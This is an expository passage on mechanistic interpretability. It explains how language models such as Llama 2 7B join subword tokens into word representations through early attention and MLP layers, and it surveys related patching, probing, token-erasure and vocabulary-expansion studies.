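A neuron can respond to "social security" only after attention has brought information about "social" to the position of "security". The search for compound-word neurons examined the neurons but not this attention step. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter study both steps, using single words split into pieces instead of phrases. They find that most of this processing in Llama 2 7B happens in Layer 1, where attention carries a signal from the first piece of a word to the last, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece's own embedding.

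### A score for split words

Busigin and Pinter start from English words that the tokenizer stores as single tokens, about 8,900 of them for Llama, and split them artificially into smaller tokens. "Shown" can become "sh" + "own" or "show" + "n". They run the model once on the split word and once on the intact word, then compare the residual stream at the last position of each run. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

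canonicity = (s · t) / (|s| |t|)

Here the vector s comes from the split word and the vector t from the intact one. The score is 1 if they point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

The researchers read both vectors at the second-to-last layer, which is Layer 30 in Llama. Although the word pieces join much earlier, reading the vectors this late shows whether the rest of the network ends up processing the split word like the intact one. The researchers also compared the vectors' similarity at every layer with the model's next-token predictions. In all twelve models they tested, the similarity agreed best with the predictions near the second-to-last layer and much less well at the last, where the stream turns into a prediction.

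Among Llama's split words, the fifth with the highest canonicity scores averaged 0.97 and shared the intact word's most likely next token 78% of the time. The bottom fifth averaged 0.65 and shared that token only 24% of the time. A score of 0.65 is therefore poor, although it may look like partial success.

| Input | Canonicity | Most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| shown | – | "in" (21%) |
| sh + own | 0.96 | "in" (20%) |
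| show + n | 0.29 | "ights" (4%) |
| cried | – | "out" (13%) |
| c + ried | 0.92 | "out" (15%) |
| cr + ied | 0.29 | "ie" (42%) |

Splitting a word at a grammatical boundary doesn't always work. "Show" + "n" separates the verb from its ending, but the model continues as if "n" were the start of "nights".

The score compares the split word with the model's own vector for the intact word, so a split that led to sensible predictions through some other representation would still score badly. It also requires a single-token version of the word, which excludes rare words, technical terms and many names, the words a model most often has to assemble.

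### Separating attention from the MLP

At the last piece of a split word, the network can use that piece's own embedding and whatever information attention brings from earlier positions. Busigin and Pinter separate these two sources with pairs of words in which one split works and the other fails.

In the first kind of pair, the last piece is the same, as in the earlier example of "po" + "or", which works, and "err" + "or", which fails. Both runs start with the same embedding at "or", so any difference there must arrive through attention. After patching Layer 1's attention output into the failed run, the researchers measured how far the result moved towards the intact word "poor":

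gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Across all such pairs, similarity to the successful word averaged 0.44 for the failed runs and 0.91 for the successful runs. Patching raised the failed runs' average to 0.69, which closes 53% of the gap.

In the second kind of pair, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", the first piece is the same, so attention reads the same earlier piece in both runs. Patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of Layer 1's MLP closed 52%. The 1% mainly confirms that the design works, because the two attention outputs had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and swapping nearly identical vectors can't change much.

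Both patches also changed the model's predictions. In the first kind of pair, patching attention raised agreement with the intact word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful split. In the second kind, patching the MLP raised it from 1.9% to 26.8%. Patching in activations from an unrelated word had almost no effect.

Layer 1 does only part of the joining. Patching the whole residual stream after Layer 1 closed about 60% of the gap in the first kind of pair, and the figure passed 80% only after Layer 2. Layer 1's attention accounted for 53 of those roughly 60 percentage points, so most of what had reached the last position by then came through it.

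These percentages cover only clear-cut cases, because the researchers kept only pairs of splits whose canonicity differed by at least 0.30. The attention patch also supplies information about "po", so it helps explain how "poor" forms but not why "err" + "or" fails to form "error".

The MLP result is harder to interpret. The last pieces differ in the second kind of pair, so an MLP output that only described "lder" might also push the run towards "folder". Patching in the output from another word with the same ending, such as "ho" + "lder", would help to show whether the MLP combines the two pieces or only describes the last one. The timing of the two steps in other models, described below, is better evidence that the pieces are combined.

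### What attention sends and what the MLP does with it

Three of the 32 attention heads in Layer 1 (24, 27 and 28) carry most of the signal. Head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter compared the heads' outputs for pairs of words that share a first piece and pairs that don't.

| Output compared | Similarity, same first piece | Similarity, different first pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All of Layer 1's attention | 0.948 | 0.739 |
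| Head 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| Head 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

Head 27's output hardly changes when the second piece changes, so the head must take almost nothing from that piece. It roughly copies the first piece.

The attention output as a whole is far less specific. If each output is the sum of a part common to all words and an unrelated part that depends on the word, a similarity of 0.739 means that the common part supplies about 74% of the squared length. This fits Busigin and Pinter's description of the signal as small but specific to the token. The important part of the signal is its direction, which differs from one first piece to another.

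Attention to the previous token is common in ordinary text too, so the researchers checked whether the effect was specific to split words. They built 1,000 sequences of two whole words and paired ones such as "the cat" and "a cat". On the same measure, the same patch closed 6% of the gap for these pairs and 51% for split words. However, "the cat" is not a unit in the way that "social security" is, so a test on compounds would show whether Layer 1 treats meaningful phrases like split words or like "the cat".

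The MLP then turns the weak signal and the local embedding into something close to the intact word's representation. When the researchers scaled the MLP, the result changed smoothly. They take this as evidence that the MLP applies a continuous transformation to its input, rather than retrieving a stored representation of the word as *From Tokens to Words* (2024) proposes. But a smooth response doesn't rule out neurons that detect particular words. If 50 neurons contribute to one word and each starts to fire at a slightly different input strength, their sum also rises gradually.

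### Words in three to six pieces

Words with more pieces take more layers to join, but the increase is uneven. Busigin and Pinter extended the first kind of pair to longer words that differ only in their first piece, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They patched the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer where the patch closed 80% of the gap. This was Layer 2 for words in two pieces, Layer 5 for three pieces, and Layer 6 for six pieces. The third piece therefore adds about three layers, and the next three together add about one.

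The distance information has to travel matters as well as the length of the word. In three-piece words that differed only in the middle piece, the patch passed 80% at Layer 3 instead of Layer 5, because the information had one less position to travel.

Attention at "tion" can read directly from "part", so in principle information doesn't have to pass through the pieces in between. To find out whether those pieces help, the researchers reversed the experiment. In the successful run, they replaced the stream at a middle piece with the stream from the failed run. The middle pieces are the same in both words, so any harm must come from what those positions had already read from the first piece.

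The middle pieces act as relays. Replacing the second piece did the most harm at Layer 2, and replacing the third did the most at Layer 3. In "participation", "ic" would pick up information about "part" and pass it on, and "ipa" would do the same slightly later. The timing depended on a piece's position, not on the length of the word.

Replacing all the middle pieces at once lowered canonicity by at most 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Even complete failure would not lower it by 100%, because a failed run keeps some similarity to the intact word. In the two-piece pairs, complete failure lowered canonicity from 0.91 to 0.44, or about 52%. If longer words are similar, the relays in a five-piece word account for perhaps two fifths of the signal, and the rest takes other routes.

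The relays also compensate for one another. In five-piece words, replacing all the relays together did 1.6 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. This redundancy may explain why words with more pieces need so little extra depth, since every new piece adds another route for the information.

### Why some models take longer

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention delivered information about the first piece and the MLP combined it with the last. The depth at which this happened varied widely, in line with how each model encodes token positions. The table gives the first layer at which patching the last position closed at least 80% of the gap.

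| Model | Position encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned absolute | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned absolute | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned absolute | 7 | 13 | 15 |
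| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned absolute | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The researchers put this at one to five layers for models with rotary encoding and five to ten for those with learned absolute positions. By then, enough information has arrived for later layers to finish the word, though the word may not yet be complete.

Learned absolute encoding adds a separate trained vector for each position, so that the model has one vector for "position 7" and another for "position 8". Rotary encoding instead rotates the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to their position. When a head compares a query at position i with a key at position j, each rotating pair of coordinates contributes an amount proportional to

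cos(θ(i − j) − φ)

Here θ is the rotation per token, and φ depends on the query and key. The contribution depends on position only through the distance i − j. When φ = θ, it is greatest at the previous token. At the usual fastest rotation, one radian per token, it falls to 54% of its peak one position to either side. At 0.01 radians per token, it falls by less than 0.01%. Fast rotations therefore let a head pick out the previous token sharply.

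Busigin and Pinter suggest that the models differ because they encode position differently. A Layer 1 head with access to relative distance can read the previous piece in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first work out which position comes just before the current one. The third method, ALiBi, which BLOOM uses, lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. It also gives access to relative position, but less sharply than rotary encoding, which could explain why BLOOM falls between the other models.

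The explanation fits all twelve models, but the researchers say they have not tested it. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) provides some support by identifying a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token regardless of meaning. The head relies mostly on the fastest rotations in the positional encoding.

Other differences between the models don't match the split. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, yet patching the stream after Layer 1 closed 83% of the gap in GPT-J and 4% in GPT-Neo. OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B have the same depth and width, but OPT reached 80% at Layer 10 and Pythia at Layer 3. However, models from one family share many design choices, and we can't rule out all of them as causes by comparing twelve models. Training two models that differ only in how they encode position would be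 a direct test.

The comparison also strengthens the case that the MLP combines the pieces. The researchers copied the MLP's output from failed runs into successful ones, layer by layer. The damage peaked within or just after the layers where attention read the first piece, and never before them. In models where attention took longer to do this, the peak also came later. If the MLP only described the last piece, the timing of the peak would not need to depend on attention.

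### What GPT-2's weights show

A model with learned absolute position embeddings can still favour nearby tokens in its first layer. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues showed this for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), mainly by decomposing its attention weights without running the model on any text.

The input to GPT-2's first layer is the sum of a token embedding e and a position embedding p. Let e and p belong to the current token, and e′ and p′ to an earlier one. Attention multiplies the two sums together, so a head's score for the earlier token expands into six terms:

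score = (eWe′ + pWp′ + pWe′ + eWp′) / (σσ′) + (be′ + bp′) / σ′

The matrix W combines the head's query and key weights, and b comes from its query bias. LayerNorm divides the two inputs by their standard deviations, σ and σ′. The formula omits terms that are the same for every earlier token, because the softmax cancels them. Three of the six terms matter most for joining word pieces.

The first term, eWe′, measures the affinity between two tokens wherever they occur. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by this term. In head 7, the top two were "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens" when joined to "iens". The term was also high in this head for "Tok" when the current token was "yo", for "Albert" when it was "Einstein", and for "North" when it was "Korea". GPT-2 divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so a token that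 scores 24 points higher than another gets e³, or about 20, times as much attention weight. Head 7's affinities ranged from about −35 to 31 in a random sample of tokens, so this term can easily determine where the head attends.

To check that these examples were not cherry-picked, the researchers compared the affinities with the frequencies of bigrams in a large collection of web text. They scored each head by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, the highest of the layer's 12 heads. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it gives its highest affinity to copies of the current token, and a token such as "iens" seldom follows itself.

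The other two terms depend only on position. One, bp′, rises almost steadily with the earlier token's position, so it favours recent tokens much as ALiBi does. The other, pWp′, rises and falls in waves but is also high for nearby tokens. After the softmax, their sum concentrates attention on the tokens just before the current one. On real text, head 7's attention roughly matched this pattern. Head 1's did not, because its strong weighting of identical tokens outweighed the effect of position.

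Head 7 therefore attends to tokens that are both nearby and likely partners. This seems to conflict with Busigin and Pinter's finding that patching the stream after Layer 1 closes only 2% of the gap in GPT-2 Large and XL. Model size may explain part of the difference, since the two teams studied different versions of GPT-2. Kamoda and colleagues also found where heads attend, which doesn't show how much usable information they move. And a general preference for nearby tokens is weaker than the ability to single out the previous one, so a model could have that preference from the start and still need several layers to join a word.

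A word that is already a single token needs no joining, so some mechanism should switch the process off. Kamoda and colleagues also note that they did not find it. Their decomposition depends on GPT-2's design. Rotary models have no position embeddings to separate out, and recent models such as Llama 3 have no biases to supply the bp′ term.

### Real text and naturally split words

The patching experiments gave the model one isolated, artificially split word at a time. Busigin and Pinter used a probe to check whether the early layers behave similarly in running text. They averaged the activations at an early layer for the 20% of split words with the highest canonicity, and did the same for the 20% with the lowest. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The further a new word's activation lies along that direction, the more likely the split is to succeed.

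At Layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words placed in Wikipedia sentences. A probe built from isolated words reached 0.91 on new words in sentences. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context. The researchers suggest using such a probe to flag badly split words before the model produces an answer, or to compare tokenizers.

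Those uses would be harder than the test, because it left out the middle 60% of words. Some of the probe's success may come from recognising the last piece, since a piece like "n" could fail in many words. But the last piece's embedding is in the stream from the start, and the scores rose over the first layers, so the probe probably reads more than that embedding.

Google DeepMind's study of Pythia 2.8B used athletes' names, which have no single-token form. Attention in Layers 0 and 1 gathered the pieces of a name at its last token. When the researchers replaced all later attention outputs with their averages, they could still read off the athlete's sport almost as accurately. As in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, attention acted first and the MLPs second. But looking up the sport took about five MLP layers, probably because the MLPs had to supply a fact about the person as well as recognise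 the name.

Two other studies found attention heads that join pieces of naturally split words. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, traced which components contributed most to each position's residual stream in Llama 2 7B, using 1,000 sentences of web text. Heads that merge subwords were among the most important in the lower layers. The method measures how close each component's output is to the sum it feeds into, so it doesn't show what would happen if that output were missing. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) examined four-token words and found early "subjoiner" heads that help build them.

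In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models text split into single characters. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a set of school science questions fell only from 97% to 93%, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 89% to 53%. The researchers then blocked attention between characters of the same original token in the first five layers, which left fewer of the original tokens recoverable from the hidden states in all three models. Accuracy also fell substantially when they blocked this attention from an early layer onwards, but much less when they started at a late layer.

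As Yang and colleagues define the block, it also stops each character from attending to itself, which might itself do some harm. Even so, the result supports the prediction that a word's representation doesn't fully form when its pieces can't exchange information early. It also extends the evidence to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, which are newer than most of the models Busigin and Pinter tested. The newest model they tested was Gemma 2, from 2024, and the largest had about seven billion parameters. Nobody has published the same paired experiments on the much larger models now in use.

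Nearly all of this work is on English, where tokenizers keep most common words whole. Harrasse, Draye and Jin (2025) report that a tokenizer's bias towards English forces the early layers to specialise in reassembling words from other languages, and that this is one cause of poor performance in those languages. Fine-tuning improved token assembly. The same two steps might handle a language that splits most words into four or five pieces, but the paired experiments don't show how well.

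### Which neurons do the joining

Busigin and Pinter patch the output of a whole MLP layer, which in Llama 2 7B combines the activations of 11,008 neurons. Their experiments show that the layer matters, but not which neurons join the word pieces or whether those neurons are polysemantic.

The same neurons could plausibly recognise compound words and join the pieces of split words, since both tasks involve recognising a combination of tokens and both seem to happen in similar layers. Gurnee and colleagues found groups of compound-word neurons in Layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. Busigin and Pinter studied split words in twelve models, including Pythia 1B. In the group of models that includes Pythia 1B, the MLP's contribution to joining pieces peaks between Layers 1 and 4. Neither study tested whether the same neurons do both tasks.

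Llama's neurons would have to compute the AND somewhat differently from the idealised neuron described earlier, since they have no bias to set a threshold. Each one takes two readings of the stream, passes one through a smooth nonlinearity f, and multiplies the results:

a = f(g·h) × (u·h)

If g responds to "po" as the previous piece and u responds to "or" as the current one, their product is large only when both are present. The neuron could still be polysemantic, because g and u can each respond to many other pieces.

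Attempts to explain how word pieces are joined in terms of single neurons have not fully succeeded. Google DeepMind's attempt on the name lookup mostly failed, and Yang and colleagues leave the neurons behind word recovery for future work. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) has the closest result, though it studied the concept "red" and not how a model joins the pieces of a word. It found that the output directions of two transcoder features for "red" could be rebuilt from a small set of neurons. The paper presents this as evidence that some features combine several polysemantic neurons into a single clear concept.

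No published study appears to have tied the MLP step to an identified group of polysemantic neurons, so that link is still an inference. To test it, researchers could look for the Layer 1 neurons that "po" + "or" needs to resemble "poor", ablate them together, and check which unrelated words also activate them. If superposition is responsible, each neuron should respond to many other words, but few of those words should activate the whole group.

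## Whether models keep an internal vocabulary of whole words

The score that Busigin and Pinter use works only for words that are single tokens, and many words are not. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un" + "h" + "appiness". *From Tokens to Words*, by Kaplan, Oren, Reif and Schwartz, proposes that models recognise such words through an inner lexicon, a learned store of words that extends well beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary.

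### Making the model name a hidden state

The logit lens can't show whether a vector represents "unhappiness", because the vocabulary has no entry for the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues instead used Patchscopes, a method that has a model express one of its hidden states in words. They ran Llama 2 7B on a word in its original context and saved the residual stream at the word's last piece. Then they gave the model a prompt that told it to repeat a word twice, with the saved vector in place of that word's embedding. The test succeeded if the model wrote all the pieces of the original word.

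Most words became readable after three to five layers, though some took up to 15. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, the model could not repeat the word from any layer's vector.

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the lexicon may lack these words. The method could also be at fault, since the early layers normally receive embeddings and might garble a vector taken from Layer 6. The successes are ambiguous too, because if the vector at "appiness" still contained "un" and "h" as separate items, the model could write out the pieces without representing the word as a unit.

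The researchers also split single-token words artificially, as Busigin and Pinter did. For these words they could use the logit lens, comparing the vectors with the input embeddings because they were looking for the current word, not the next one. At Layer 15, the vector at the last piece was closest to the original word's embedding for more than 80% of words. Patching had most of its effect much earlier, at Layers 1 and 2, but a vector can carry enough information to identify a word long before it resembles that word's embedding.

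Typos made the task harder. "Develpoment", for instance, becomes "de" + "vel" + "p" + "oment". At the best layer, the vector matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time. The mechanism must therefore accept inexact matches, because a lexicon that accepted only exact sequences of pieces would have no entry for most misspellings.

### Telling words from nonwords

If a model has a lexicon, it should represent real words differently from meaningless strings. Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words. They kept each token in a typical position, so "ing" still came last. They classified each new string by checking whether the four vectors most similar to its own in a labelled set came from words or nonwords.

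In the first layers of Llama 2 7B, this method did little better than chance. Accuracy rose sharply between Layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in Layer 13. The method mistakenly classified the rare word "Unitarianism" as gibberish and the invented "nonwith" as a word, which suggests that familiarity affects its classifications.

The model might only be detecting that certain tokens often occur together. To check this, the researchers repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where accuracy reached only 61%. They conclude that the distinction depends on having a complete word. However, the model has also processed fewer tokens at that point, so it has less information of any kind, and the control weakens the co-occurrence explanation but doesn't rule it out.

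### Token erasure

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for a side effect of a model recognising a word. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to read nearby tokens from the residual stream. For example, one probe might read the current token at Layer 5, and another the token before it.

At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply within those layers, for both "Star" and "Wars". The same happened at the last token of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits. Accuracy did not drop sharply at the first and middle tokens of names. Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole.

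They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens:

ψ = (δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ ±δ(t, i)) / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop between Layers 1 and 9 in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token at position t + i. The sum covers every position t in the sequence, with i = −1 and i = −2. Each drop is added if position t + i lies inside the sequence and subtracted if it lies before it. The extra term, δ(q, 0), is the drop for the last token at its own position.

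Suppose that for "Cal" + "g" + "ary", the probabilities for tokens inside the word all fall by 0.8, and those for tokens before the word fall by 0.1. The formula has four terms of the first kind and three of the second, so the score is (4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.1) / 7 = 0.41. The fragment "g" + "ary" scores −0.02, because the fall for "Cal" is now subtracted. The score is therefore higher for complete words than for parts of words.

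Feucht and colleagues used the score to divide documents into the highest-scoring sequences that didn't overlap, and kept those that appeared more than once. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. Split words and named entities, such as "North Dakota", made up 44.9% of these, but the list included less than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of about 900 sequences were split words or entities. Others were longer expressions, such as "gold medalists", and some were arbitrary fragments, such as "order of the NK". Llama 3's tokenizer has four times as many tokens, so fewer words need joining, and the researchers suggest that its implicit vocabulary consists of larger units. Nobody has a list of the true units, so it is hard to tell an unexpected unit from an error.

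Besides erasure, a high score can partly reflect information arriving from the surrounding text. For a two-token sequence, erasing its own tokens can contribute at most 2/5 = 0.4, yet "storm", which Llama 2 splits into two tokens, scored 0.716. By the formula, the rest must come from earlier tokens becoming easier to read between Layers 1 and 9.

Erasure has several possible explanations. Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt one of them, that the probes saw too few names in training. If that were the cause, accuracy would also have dropped sharply at the first and middle tokens, and they found that the names were about as rare in the probes' training data as the other test sequences.

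Alternatively, facts about the person or place may overwrite the tokens once the model has recognised the name. The neurons in OPT that lower the score of the token that triggers them could also contribute to erasure, even if the model has no lexicon.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word. A linear probe can miss information that the stream holds in another form. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 2 can spell out most split words from vectors at Layers 5 to 7, so the spelling must still be recoverable from the vector together with the model's weights. The two findings support each other, because if the separate pieces are hard to read at those layers, the model is less likely to be repeating words by copying their pieces.

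### Reading text in unusual tokens

A model that can rebuild words should be able to handle text split in ways that were absent from its training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Broken Tokens?* on 20 benchmarks with three instruction-tuned models (models given extra training to follow requests). The researchers split the text either at random into smaller valid tokens or into single characters. The table shows the average share of normal performance each model kept.

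| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The lower scores overstate the models' ability, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On one set of difficult science questions, OLMo's score fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters, and guessing among four answers would score about 25%.

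Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, did far worse when they had to write an answer. One began its reply to a question split into single characters with "I aam glade tio hear". But when asked to repeat a single split word, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B got 90.8% right, compared with 92.0% for the instruction-tuned version. Both versions did about as well as chance when asked which of two words was misspelled and which was only oddly split.

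Zheng and colleagues infer that both versions recognise the words but treat the odd splits as spelling mistakes. The base model continues in the same style, while instruction tuning teaches a model to answer fluently however the question is written. Poor output is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to recognise the input.

Unusual splits sometimes improved accuracy. Splitting text into single characters raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at matching code to a description from 68.6% to 82.9%. Grouping digits in threes from the right, as people write large numbers, raised its accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%. If the early layers converted every split back to the standard tokens and discarded information about the original split, these changes should have made no difference.

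### Rebuilding words from characters

Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind this robustness in three models. At each character position, they listed the five tokens whose input embeddings best matched the hidden state. Their recovery score is the share of the original tokens that appear in these lists. The table gives the range of scores over four question-answering benchmarks, using each model's best layer.

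| Model | Original tokens recovered | Accuracy lost with characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the score doesn't predict robustness across model families. It predicts robustness better within a family. Larger Qwen models recovered more words in their early layers and lost less accuracy on easy science questions, with drops of 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Qwen's lower scores come mainly from longer tokens. It recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters.

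A recoverable word might still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers removed the part of each hidden state that pointed towards the original word:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩w

Here w is the word's vector in the unembedding. If w has length 1, the new h has no component in that direction. They applied this at the word's own characters, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers but hardly changed when they started in the late ones. In Llama, only about a quarter of the original tokens were readable in the early layers, yet removing those caused much of the drop in accuracy.

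The result is the best evidence that the models use the recovered words. But starting earlier also means intervening in more layers, which could do more harm whatever direction one removes. Removing an unrelated direction of similar size from the same layers would separate the two effects.

Yang and colleagues asked for the capital of France in single characters, and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When they kept the word "France" from forming by blocking attention among its six characters, the probability of "Paris" fell to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still answered with capital cities but had lost most of the information about which country was meant.

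### Lookup or composition

All these studies suggest that models form something like a word from its pieces, but they differ on whether the MLP does this by lookup or composition. In a lookup, certain neurons respond to a particular combination of pieces, and their output weights supply a stored vector for the word. In composition, the MLP applies a general transformation to any pieces, so it could also produce a sensible vector for a combination absent from its training data.

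Kaplan and colleagues argue that models look up whole words in an internal vocabulary. When they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs alone, the intended word often appeared a few layers before it did in the residual stream. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, at about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read in the residual stream with the lens fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect. This difference is partly a result of the method, since they used the same lens to choose which outputs to delete and to measure the effect.

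A second experiment avoids that problem by measuring the model's answers. The researchers split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals. Its accuracy was 88% normally, 74% after random deletions, and 41% after they deleted the outputs that matched the country's name. The MLPs evidently supply a vector for the whole name, and later layers use it. But an MLP would write that vector to the residual stream whether it composed the vector or looked it up, so the experiment can't show which happens.

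Busigin and Pinter's scaling experiment, which they cite as evidence for composition, could also give a smooth curve if the model used a lookup. They scaled the MLP's output, after any lookup had happened, and halving a stored vector leaves the same vector at half strength. The experiment does count against a single all-or-nothing entry, but Kaplan and colleagues don't propose one. They describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors and may store a word in more than one layer.

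As Feucht and colleagues point out, nobody could predict the meaning of "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling", so the weights must hold some information about that particular combination. However, *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in most of the six models it tested, the geometry of word representations matches that of simple sums of their pieces' representations. The word representations also keep surface features such as word length. Both can be true if the sum accounts for most of a word's vector and a smaller, learned correction adds what is specific to the word.

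Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, found signs that models build words in stages. For example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L" + "ay" + "la". The model could produce "Lay" from the first layer's vector at "ay", and "Layla" from the fifth layer's vector at "la". They saw the same progression in several languages and concluded that the lexicon is compositional, with fragments as intermediate units. But a decoder processes "ay" without access to the "la" that follows, so it may have looked up "Lay" as a complete word rather than as a fragment of "Layla".

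Superposition makes it harder to tell whether a network stores whole words or builds them from parts. Suppose "patrolling" activates 50 neurons, each of which also responds to a hundred other words. The vector for "patrolling" is then the sum of 50 output vectors, none of which represents only that word. The network has stored the word, since training set the weights to produce this sum, but it also builds the word from reusable parts.

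Kaplan and colleagues' nonwords can't show whether a model combines word pieces by a general rule or only looks up words it has stored, because shuffled pieces have no meaning to compose. New words with a clear meaning, such as "unphotocopyable", would be a better test. A general rule should produce a useful vector for such a word, while a pure lookup would have no entry for it.

### Adding words to the vocabulary

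If the vector at a word's last piece represents the whole word, it should also work as the embedding of a new token. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B. For each split word that the model could name, they took the vector from the earliest layer at which it could do so. They rotated this vector into the input embedding space, using a rotation fitted to the model's existing tokens, and did the same for the unembedding. Finally, they trained two small correction matrices on 20 million tokens and left the rest of the model unchanged.

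On English Wikipedia, the expanded model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original. When the researchers started each new token from the average of its pieces' embeddings, accuracy was 47.3%. The gap between these two versions was much larger on Arabic Wikipedia, at 53.2% against 21.1%. Both had the same extra training, so the difference comes from the starting vectors. This is good evidence that the hidden state holds more than a blend of the word's pieces and that the model can use it as a unit.

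The new tokens reduced the number of tokens in the text by 10.5% to 14.5%. Such reductions matter most for languages that tokenizers split into many small pieces. Mehta and colleagues compared translations of the same text in 111 languages, using the tokenizer of the open model Qwen3. Odia, an Indian language with its own script, needed about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters, and Hindi needed more than four times as many. Users who pay by the token therefore pay more for the same content and wait longer for answers.

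The usual remedy is to add the most frequent strings to the vocabulary. Mehta and colleagues instead added words that the model could already produce from its hidden states. In five heavily split languages, this gave a better trade-off between token count and accuracy. Using the hidden states as the new words' starting embeddings improved scores by about 20 points over other methods in several languages with non-Latin scripts. For languages in the Latin alphabet, averaging the embeddings of each word's pieces worked best.

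The whole-word method can save only a limited number of tokens because it can add only words that appear in a small sample of text. Mehta and colleagues' method, FragMend, also adds fragments that the model can name, like "Lay" in "Layla". With only 1,000 training sequences, it added two to three times as many items as the whole-word method. It saved more tokens in every language they tested, usually with a small loss of accuracy. It also needed a filter to exclude items shorter than three characters, because these can make the tokenizer split other text less efficiently. In one configuration, the filter raised the score on a Gujarati reading test from 50.1 to 65.4.

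Both methods depend on what the model has already learned, so they help least with the languages whose words it has learned least well. When Kaplan and colleagues tested Llama 2 on about 4,400 Arabic words, it could name only 16% of them, compared with roughly 72% of the English words they tested. Mehta and colleagues got poor results in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic, which they attribute to weaker hidden states.

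## How late layers turn meanings back into tokens

A model that has combined the tokens "un", "h" and "appiness" into one representation can process the word as a unit, but it can only output tokens. Elhage and colleagues called the conversion back into tokens "re-tokenization", and the term covers two claims that need separate evidence.

The narrow claim is that the model represents a word of several tokens, such as "unhappiness", before writing it, and that neurons in the late layers then produce those tokens in order. The broad claim is that late layers convert whatever the model represents about the context into scores for the next token. The broad claim could be true even if every word were a single token.

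Part of the broad claim is true by design. The unembedding reads only the final residual stream vector, so that vector must contain the prediction. We still need evidence about which components put it there and whether they are mostly in the late layers. The narrow claim could be entirely false, because a model might choose each piece of a word from the context and the pieces so far, without representing the word they will form.

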